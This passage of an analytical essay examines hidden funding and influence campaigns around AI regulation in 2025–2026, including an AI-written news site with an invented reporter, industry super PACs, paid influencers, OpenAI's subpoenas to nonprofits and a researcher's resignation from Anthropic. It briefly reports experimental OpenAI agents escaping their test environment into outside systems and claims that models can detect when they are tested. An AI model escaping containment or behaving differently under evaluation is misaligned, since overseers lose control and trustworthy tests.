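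Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law requires risk assessments, protocols for users who talk about suicide, and independent audits. By default, a child may use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Parents can change these limits, or block access for children under 16.

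OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on August 28 that it "strongly supports" the bill, and cited its work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It described the bill as building on measures it had "long supported," but its lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 a year earlier. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have preferred this bill to what voters or juries would otherwise impose.

The coalition probably had little effect on the result. Common Sense Media had already shown that it was willing to take the issue to voters, and Bauer-Kahan had been working on it before the coalition existed. OpenAI's public support in August probably helped more than endorsements from groups that felt misled.

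### The network around Leading the Future

OpenAI's connection to other hidden campaigns is less direct. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. It supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Its main backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Fortune (2025), its leaders are Josh Vlasto, a media strategist for the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Zac Moffatt, the chief executive of Targeted Victory. Targeted Victory is the consulting firm whose employee said the protesters in a Humans First photograph were AI-generated. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI.

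Much of the evidence about these campaigns comes from Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an organization that investigates and criticizes AI companies. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) notes that The Midas Project also runs Model Republic, where most of Johnston's findings appeared. An anonymous account called Doomer Daylight had also been attacking Johnston. One reader told Model Republic that it should identify its writers and funders, which is a fair request of a publication about hidden money. OpenAI had already subpoenaed funding records from some of its critics.

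In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from "Michael Chen," a reporter for a news site called Acutus. Chen offered only a written interview and had already chosen the headline. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found no sign that Chen existed. In the site's public code, Johnston found fields for an "AI interviewer" and a button for generating a draft. The records showed that whoever approved the articles typically spent 44 seconds on the corrections and published 10 seconds later. Johnston traced the site towards OpenAI through a chain of connections:

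| Claim | Evidence | Weakness or reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of Acutus | An AI detector flagged 91 of 94 articles as wholly or partly AI-written, and the site's code contains tools for generating them | Detectors make mistakes, but the code points the same way |
| Novus Public Affairs, a Republican PR firm, ran it | Its president wrote or shared two of the four X posts that linked to the site, and many articles suited its clients | Circumstantial |
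| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus lists the firm as a client | The list does not show what the work was |
| Targeted Victory is tied to Leading the Future | Moffatt leads both | None |
| Leading the Future's money reached Acutus | The super PAC said that one of its vendors had used the site | It said it had not known, and that it had dismissed the vendor |
| OpenAI was behind it | Brockman gave to the super PAC, and Lehane helped set it up | OpenAI denies funding or directing it |

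Leading the Future's reply confirms what Johnston could only infer, that somebody working for the super PAC used Acutus. It doesn't show that the super PAC's leaders ordered the articles. Only about 15 percent of the site's articles were about AI, and others favored drug companies, property developers and Republican Senate candidates. Acutus therefore looks more like a service that a PR firm offered to many clients than something OpenAI built. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that the trail of ownership appears to lead back to OpenAI, which goes further than this evidence allows.

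PauseAI had reason to be angry. "Michael Chen" had written to it in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism," and Acutus was quick to condemn the group after the attack on Altman's home. Acutus also published a list of the clients of a video company run by John Sherman, the podcaster whom CAIS had briefly hired, and reported asking each client whether they would keep working with him. A business owner who received that question might drop Sherman to avoid trouble, without learning who wanted the answer.

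### Activists who may not exist

Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X: "Doomers are dumb," which mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer," which posed as one of them. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, John Doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to tech companies to sabotage their data centers' cooling.

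Part of the evidence is who shared the posts. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* reports that almost all the amplification came from people affiliated with the super PAC, including Vlasto, and from Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the big technology companies, and it states the accusation as fact in its headline. Sharing a post shows that someone approves of it or finds it useful, but people often share posts by accounts they don't control.

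If the network ran John Doomer, its supporters were blaming activists for violent language that the network was producing. The suspicion that it ran the account is stronger than the rumor about oil companies and the soup protests, because John Doomer had no known donor, no organization and no history in the movement. A fake extremist could damage PauseAI with little effort, since people outside the movement can't easily tell who belongs to it.

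The participation test is easy to apply to these accounts, because an invented activist cannot choose to take part in anything. It is harder to apply to the nearly one million "grassroots" supporters that Build American AI claims. Johnston attributes the list to extensive paid advertising. Like the consultants Walker studied, advertising can reach people who sincerely agree, but clicking on an ad is weak evidence of commitment and gives the person no say in what the group does.

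### Is Leading the Future OpenAI?

OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. In June 2026 it added that Brockman's donations were personal and that it did not direct the super PAC. Lehane acknowledged helping to set up Leading the Future but denied involvement in its daily decisions. When the *New York Times* asked about the connection, a spokesman pointed to the company's child-safety proposals, which included the measure the coalition was created to promote.

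Obsolete argues against these denials. Brockman gave $25 million and told WIRED that such donations served OpenAI's mission. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, though OpenAI denied being one. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it* separately examines Leamer's ties to Targeted Victory. Dave Kasten, the critic of PauseAI US, says that congressional offices routinely describe the super PAC's goals as OpenAI's.

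The denials may be accurate about the company's own money, but they are less convincing about its influence, because the people who helped create the super PAC were still running parts of OpenAI. However, none of this evidence shows that Brockman or Lehane knew about Acutus or the anonymous accounts. The case against OpenAI is much stronger for the child-safety coalition, because OpenAI's own lawyers created the committee and one of its staff signed the paperwork.

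### Influencers who did not say they were paid

In May 2026 WIRED published Lorenz's account of a campaign that had tried to recruit her. A marketing agency called SM4 was offering influencers deals on behalf of Build American AI, such as $5,000 for a TikTok video warning about Chinese AI. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), some of the influencers were left of center. The evidence that Build American AI was the client is unusually direct, because it came from an SM4 employee who was trying to hire the reporter.

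Johnston's earlier suspicions were based on less evidence. In January, Johnston (2026) noticed in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* that more than a dozen conservative influencers had posted similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop advanced AI chips from going to China. Similar wording suggests coordination, but influencers also copy one another without being paid.

By November, Model Republic had better evidence about such campaigns. Its *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced the links in influencers' posts and found that many passed through the same tracking address before reaching the promoted article. Some of the final addresses contained the tag "urban_legend." Urban Legend is an influencer marketing firm, and an older link from a creator who had confirmed working for it took the same route. Using this method, Model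 Republic identified more than 80 influencers and at least two dozen AI campaigns. Most posts did not say they were advertisements. Urban Legend declined to comment.

The links are better evidence of who the middleman was than of who the client was. One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI, but many of the campaigns attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke," which is hard to explain if OpenAI's allies were paying for everything. Others defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, the country that SM4's influencers were supposed to present as a threat. Several promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, whose newsletter had accused Humans First of being astroturf. Readers of those posts would have wanted to know who was paying to spread the articles, though the payments don't make Schachtel's criticism wrong, and Schachtel may not have known about them.

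FLI also pays online creators through a digital media program, which had funded 30 projects by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The program's public application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Anyone can learn that the program exists, which was not true of most of the industry's campaigns. But unless creators say in their videos who paid for them, that openness helps viewers no more than OpenAI's state filing helped the children's groups.

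## The charge that AI safety concern is manufactured, and OpenAI's subpoenas

Some critics of AI safety make a much larger accusation than the one against Humans First. They say a few rich donors fund the research on AI risk, the policy experts, the journalism and the protests, so the apparent agreement among them is bought. OpenAI acted on a related suspicion in 2025, when its lawyers used a lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand that several nonprofit critics name all their funders.

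### How one donor can look like a consensus

A US senator who wanted to know in 2023 whether advanced AI was dangerous might have asked an aide who specialized in AI, listened to an expert from a Georgetown University think tank, and read in the news that hundreds of prominent people had signed a warning about extinction. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023) showed that Open Philanthropy might have paid for all three of these seemingly independent opinions.

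The aide's salary could have come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon the year before. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million in two grants to the think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and $5.2 million to CAIS, which organized the warning.

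If a donor funds people who already worry about AI, those people get the jobs in which senators ask them for advice, and the doubters find other work. Nobody has to lie or take orders. This is philanthropic channeling applied to expert opinion. By 2026 critics could also point to funding for journalists and protesters. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* describes how Tarbell, an organization that funds reporting on AI, pays the salaries of journalists who spend up to two years at outlets such as Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge. CAIS had also lent Humans First its startup money.

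Open Philanthropy's spokesman told Politico that the organization played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Horizon's director said that the program did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, but didn't say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

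Politico's sources on both sides partly blamed Congress, which had very few staff who understood the technology. Someone was going to supply that expertise, and technology companies would have readily done so. But the shortage made it more important for lawmakers to know who was paying for the help they received. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

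### A charge with two opposite motives

Most of the critics Politico quoted in 2023 thought Open Philanthropy's money helped AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. It might also lead to a licensing system that only the largest companies could afford to comply with. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, though he promised to give any profits to charity. Open Philanthropy replied that the rules would burden the biggest companies most.

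A week later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded groups, most linked to effective altruism, had recently appeared in Washington. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, began adding up the grants. Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's AI debate, puts the total at half a billion dollars since 2014, excluding money for work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

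By November 2025 the accusation had reached the White House, with the motive reversed. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, which by then put the donors' spending at more than $1 billion. Weiss-Blatt called the field a top-down movement, not a grassroots one. As evidence that the movement had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

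Raji and Sacks started from much the same list of grants, but Raji worried that the donors were protecting the leading AI companies, while Sacks thought they were turning the public against AI. The list is good evidence of who paid, but people evidently read into it whatever purpose they already suspected.

In 2026 the charge became about party politics. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion* (Curtis, 2026) drew on a Fox News report to argue that Green Party figures and Democratic activists were behind Humans First. The main evidence was that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had organized one of the July protests against data centers, and that people at another protest held signs against the immigration agency ICE. Any local group could register its own protest, so this shows that left-wing people also dislike data centers, not that they run Humans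 First. The article begins by promoting the Innovation Council, which supports Trump's plan to speed up AI.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a cycle in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicize alarming results, subsidized journalists report them, and the resulting fear creates more demand for evaluators. Parts of this are true. For example, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents. But the breach happened regardless of who paid for the investigation, and a cycle like this would also exist if the evaluators were right. Much of the article's case rests on personal connections, such as an OpenAI adviser's earlier proposals for restricting Trump's Facebook account.

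### Where the money goes

Weiss-Blatt's latest map, from October 2026, puts the field's funding at $2.879 billion. About 71 percent of that, or roughly $2 billion, comes from Coefficient Giving. Such a high share supports the complaint that AI safety depends too much on one funder, which would be a reasonable worry even if every grant were wise.

But the total covers funding for the whole field, from research on the inner workings of neural networks to public organizing, and most of that field has no contact with the public. Weiss-Blatt's 2025 map had hundreds of entries, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants includes $1.6 million for the running costs of Timaeus, a research group, and $140,382 for training camps.

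The Bull Moose Project claimed that a network around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and that donors had publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *New York Post*'s presentation of these claims deceptive. The same article put donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organizations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. The rest probably includes spending on other causes, since Coefficient Giving also funds work such as cage-free egg campaigns.

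Future money is an even weaker explanation, because it can't have caused opinions that Americans held in 2025. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a possible $40 billion a year that depends on two AI companies listing their shares. That much money could change the field completely, and the people who run small groups should think about it now.

Very little of the money seems to reach groups that protest or have members. These are some of the amounts for which there are public figures:

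| Recipient | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $97 million | Two Open Philanthropy grants, the second in 2021 |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | The grant on which it runs |
| RAND, a think tank | $15.5 million | Two Open Philanthropy grants in 2023, the larger for biosecurity |
| PauseAI | Under $600,000 | All its spending in its first three years |
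| PauseAI US | $200,000 | One grant from FLI |

Weiss-Blatt's total is about 4,800 times what PauseAI spent. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods, and the total counts gifts to a whole field while PauseAI's figure counts a single group's expenses. It also leaves out other protest groups. But even if all of them together had received $10 million, far more than the grants in the table, that would be only about a third of one percent of the total.

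Small sums can matter. A loan was enough to start Humans First, and advertising can reach a large audience without local organization. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the YouTube program *SciShow* got 1.8 million views. If donors have manufactured public concern, they more likely did so through paid videos than through PauseAI's marches.

### Does public worry follow the money?

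One way to check whether donors created the public's concern is to look at polls. If they did, concern should have grown along with the donors' spending, and people should worry about the same things as the donors.

The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, has asked Americans the same question for several years. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. Millions of people first tried ChatGPT in that period, but FLI's letter and the CAIS statement were also in the news, so either could explain the jump. The change from 2023 to 2025 is more informative, because Weiss-Blatt's count of the money rose from half a billion dollars to more than a billion while Pew's figure slipped from 52 to 50 percent.

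Her two counts may define the field differently, and donors could argue that their money kept concern from falling. But if the purpose was to frighten the public, this is a poor return on half a billion dollars.

Sacks's international comparison has a similar problem. The figures come from an Ipsos survey in which only 40 percent of Canadians and 36 percent of people in the Netherlands thought AI did more good than harm. Indonesia and Thailand were nearly as optimistic as China. American grants are unlikely to explain Dutch pessimism. PauseAI's founder is Dutch, but the group's budget is too small to turn a country against a technology.

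The public's worries also differ from the donors', since the Seismic Foundation found that people rank extinction last, and Weiss-Blatt seems to agree. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, which lists the newsletter's recent issues, includes one on a study of how the public responded to warnings of doomsday. According to the summary, years of messages about human extinction "failed to resonate." It is difficult to argue both that the campaign failed to persuade people and that it explains what they think.

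This may have begun to change in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon brought the debate about extinction to millions of people. But Americans had already been uneasy about AI for years.

Industry spending also tests whether money can manufacture public opinion on AI. The super PAC Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 and had drifted into supporting a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. They conclude that voters overwhelmingly want regulation and that no amount of campaign money can overcome this. They cite no poll, and their newsletter, Transformer, depends on funding from Coefficient Giving. The safety side was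 also spending millions by then, some of it from Anthropic and from employees of AI companies. The race therefore doesn't prove that campaign money is powerless, but it does suggest that persuading people of an opinion they don't want is difficult even with a large budget.

Donors probably deserve much of the credit or blame for what Congress heard about AI in 2023. They paid for experts, which made those who worry about catastrophe easy to find. They can also turn general unease about AI into a specific demand, as Humans First tried to do. Their funding doesn't settle whether the experts are right. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that AI developers themselves see some chance of extinction, and that rich people sharing this view is no argument against it.

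### OpenAI asks who pays its critics

Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. OpenAI replied that Musk was harassing it, and suspected that he or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was using nonprofits to help. In August 2025 its lawyers began sending these groups subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence.

A sheriff's deputy delivered an OpenAI subpoena to Encode's Nathan Calvin as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode had three full-time employees. It had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and was working on SB 53, a bill the California legislature was still debating, which would make large AI companies more open about safety and protect employees who report problems.

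*OpenAI #15*, a hostile account of the affair by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the nine requests. Several concerned Musk directly, such as whether he had helped found Encode or given it money. But the fifth was for the identity of every funder, with dates and amounts. The sixth was for all documents about OpenAI's governance, and the seventh was for all documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI. An honest answer to the seventh could have shown OpenAI which people, including its former employees, had spoken to its opponents about the bill.

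NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits with subpoenas. Besides Encode, they included Ekō and the following five:

| Group | What OpenAI wanted or suspected | Reply or background |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | All funders, and all documents on OpenAI's governance | Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said Musk gave it nothing and that it had raised under $75,000 the year before |
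| San Francisco Foundation | Any links to Musk, Zuckerberg or Meta, and everything about OpenAI's structure | It had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Documents on two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring | It had filed no brief in Musk's case |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | A link to Musk, because its chair lived in a house owned by "Tesla Place, LLC" | The owners, an elderly couple, said the street used to be called Tesla Street |
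| FLI | Broad requests, sent to its president in August and to the institute in October | It called them "quite broad" and said it would carry on with its work |

The details about the house come from The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, and most of the other details come from The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025). The Verge and NBC News are both on The Dossier's list of newsrooms that have hosted Tarbell's reporters, but that matters little here because OpenAI itself published the requests.

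Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas after Calvin went public in October. Fortune (2025) quotes him as wanting to know whether Encode was working with people who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Lawyers usually start with broad wording, such as the demand for "all" documents on SB 53, and then negotiate. Kwon also said OpenAI had never opposed the bill, although it had written to the governor asking for changes that Calvin thought would gut it.

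OpenAI's subpoenas were partly fair. Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit, and a company that believes a rival is secretly paying its critics will want to find out whether it's true. The suspicion had some basis in FLI's case, since Musk gave the institute $10 million for research in 2015.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned with several of the groups, thought the explanation did not fit the facts well. Nonprofits often file briefs on questions of public interest, and Page called it highly unusual for a party to subpoena them for doing so. Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed briefs, but like Encode, they had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon in effect confirmed this connection by saying that OpenAI had subpoenaed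 the others because they also seemed to oppose the restructuring.

### Public questions and legal demands

Anyone may ask an advocacy group who funds it, and the group should usually answer. A subpoena is different because it threatens the group with a court order, and this one would have given the answers to the company the group was trying to restrain. American courts have long recognized the danger of forced disclosure. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because exposed members would face reprisals. In 2021 it protected donors to the foundation arm of Americans for Prosperity, one of the Tea Party's sponsors, from a California disclosure rule. Both cases concerned demands by states, but the same principle can limit what a party to a lawsuit may demand from outsiders.

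OpenAI's conduct weakens its demand for openness about funding. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary told the *San Francisco Standard* that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them." A few months later, O'Leary signed the papers for the child-safety coalition whose organizers did not tell their partners about OpenAI's involvement.

Most of the groups responded publicly. Calvin waited until SB 53 was law to post an account of the deputy's visit, because he didn't want to distract from the bill while it was before the governor. Encode denied ever receiving money from Musk or speaking to him. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked only whether Musk was funding The Midas Project, the answer would have been a simple "man I wish." Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his career at risk.

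The publicity probably hurt OpenAI more than the groups, but the subpoenas still burdened the groups. Encode found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that even fighting such a demand is expensive, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that reporters were now writing about subpoenas instead of the restructuring.

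The court also had doubts about OpenAI's demands. On August 29, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI would have to wait before gathering more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy it, or about Meta's part in that offer (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The judge had seen how much OpenAI was trying to collect on these subjects. The ruling covered only some of what the subpoenas asked for, and left the lawyers to settle the requests for lists of funders.

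Encode formally objected to handing over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon says Encode's lawyers claimed some of the documents did not exist and refused to produce others. He said the period for gathering evidence was over by October. Lawyers told Johnston that The Midas Project did not have to produce everything, and as of October it had avoided doing so. The Midas Project later investigated Acutus and the paid influencers.

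In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Tabios, 2026). By then OpenAI had completed its restructuring, and its nonprofit foundation held 26 percent of the business. The San Francisco Foundation was still objecting. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Bell complained that OpenAI's foundation and the company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles" and had largely the same board.

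## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the dispute over who organized it

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Within days, some critics of AI safety were arguing that effective altruists had planned the resignation, much as OpenAI's lawyers had looked for a hidden sponsor behind a handful of small nonprofits.

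### The resignation and the protests

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text, and about four months at Anthropic. He wrote in a post that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

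Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that competition would later push the company to skip steps in its oversight, and that models can now detect when someone is testing them. Reporters could not check his prediction as they could a leaked memo. How seriously to take his warning therefore depended partly on whether he was honest and well informed, which made his connections an obvious target.

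Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's who led Anthropic's work on alignment science, soon replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His reply makes it hard to claim that Coxon misreported what people inside the company think, but it does not rebut the view that the whole company exaggerates the danger to make its products sound powerful.

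Coxon's finances are also evidence against the claim that his resignation was a marketing stunt. Anthropic's shares vest after six months, and he left two months before that, so he kept none and no longer stood to gain if the company's value rose. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept some financial interest in the industry.

On September 14 Axios reported that Coxon would speak the next day with Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon at a "Pro-Human Assembly," which FLI was organizing. The other speakers were to include Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. Bannon and the union leader Randi Weingarten had already backed FLI's declaration in the spring, so Coxon was joining an existing alliance as an industry insider.

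That Friday, September 18, protesters marched outside the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, also mentions protests in Poland and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington. The T-shirts and robots show that somebody prepared for the march, but most marches take preparation. Eastman calls the marchers "a small but vocal contingent." That is a modest turnout ten days after a post with more than 100 million views, and it fits PauseAI's view that people join protests through friends more than through publicity.

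### The publicist

Coxon insisted that he was not working with any outside organization. On September 24, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that he was. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, copies Pirate Wires' summary of its report.

According to that summary, several sources said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source with "direct knowledge" said that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of halting AI development, to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

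The claim about Soares matters more, because if DEY. booked Soares in advance, somebody at the firm knew that the resignation was coming, and it was at least partly a planned launch. Hiring the firm to handle requests would be weaker evidence of planning, since anyone whose post reaches 100 million people in a day will get more requests than one person can handle, and a firm that already works on the subject is a natural choice. Both claims rest on unnamed sources, and Soares gives interviews about AI often enough that an overlap could be a coincidence.

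The summary doesn't name anyone who paid DEY. or give the date when Coxon began working with it. Without those facts, nobody can tell whether a donor funded the publicity or Coxon accepted help after his post spread. If the report is right, though, his denial was false or at best out of date, and the public learned about the firm from a reporter 16 days after the resignation. FLI's role was easier to see because Axios named it as the organizer the day before the assembly.

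Sincere people use publicists, and the companies Coxon criticized have press offices. But a sincere person can still be part of a campaign that someone else controls. Dawn Connor, the student who defended for-profit colleges, meant what she said, although the colleges' representatives had come up with her group. It would help to know whether anyone else chose what Coxon said or when he said it. Pirate Wires' summary offers some evidence, but only about the timing.

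### The case for a planned campaign

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, makes the fullest version of the argument based on Coxon's past. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, writes that he took the story more or less at face value until he and his son looked into what Coxon had done before joining OpenAI.

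In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. He received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, according to the Capital Research Center. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers nonprofit, long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

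Goertzel concludes that Coxon was worried about AI before he worked on it, joined the companies with that worry in mind, and timed his departure. He grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". His main objection is that Coxon presented himself as a programmer who had become alarmed because of the work.

The biography, if accurate, is useful because readers should know that Coxon had moved in these circles for years. But the scholarship was for people who already cared about the long-term future, so he probably held these beliefs before he received the money. He also received it four years before he resigned, and spent three of those years at OpenAI. He may have arrived worried and become more worried by what he saw there. Coxon told Axios that he quit because of the pressure to win, together with models that are harder to monitor.

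Goertzel's suspicion about the date is reasonable. If Coxon had waited for his shares, he would have left in November, after the midterm elections, when a warning would have had less political effect. His financial sacrifice is therefore good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that the timing was accidental. He may also have thought the danger too urgent to wait.

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes a broader accusation made on X by Parker Thayer, a researcher who has worked for the Capital Research Center. Thayer described what he saw as the start of a sophisticated, well-funded operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion." He had noticed that people who expect AI to cause human extinction shared Coxon's post in its first minutes, when shares do most to make a post spread. He wrote that their organizations draw on the same funders as the AI companies,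 and named Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both of whom have invested in Anthropic. He also found it "fortuitous" that the resignation came so close to Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.

People who worry about extinction are the most likely to follow a researcher who shares that worry, so they would have seen the post early even if no one had alerted them. The coincidence with the bill would be stronger evidence of coordination if Thayer had found a message or meeting linking Coxon to Sanders's office before September 8, but Ough mentions neither.

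Accounts of the motive also conflict. Investors in Anthropic would lose a great deal of money if the government regulated AI out of existence. Ough describes a different theory, in which the leading companies welcome public alarm because it leads to rules that only they can afford to follow. Critics of Open Philanthropy's grants had disagreed about the motive in the same way.

Elon Musk replied to Thayer that the groundwork for this "psy op" had been "prepared for a long time." By September 25, Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had all endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Musk apparently thought the policy was sensible even though he was suspicious of some of its supporters.

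### Who was behind "Pacing the Frontier"?

*INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative student newspaper the Stanford Review, traces the campaign to July. On July 21, OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his AI bill. On July 28, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

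Wang argues that effective altruists used the breach, the letter and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. The evidence is mostly about who helped with the letter, which had "organizational support from two independent nonprofits," Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, whose general counsel received an OpenAI subpoena at dinner. Wang tries to trace both nonprofits to effective altruism, with mixed results.

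The strongest link is Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, whose ties to the movement are real and long-standing. Hedley has had an account on the movement's main forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025 and advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. But that fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley became a director, so the money has no bearing on the letter.

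The case against Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, is thin. Wang cites his job at the Roots of Progress Institute, but the institute promotes technological progress, so the job is weak evidence of a plot to slow it. Wang also cites Adler's donation to a political committee whose money comes mostly from a group that Anthropic funds. Adler was giving money to a cause Anthropic also supports, which doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else paid him. He used to work on safety at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation for his interest in what AI companies' employees think.

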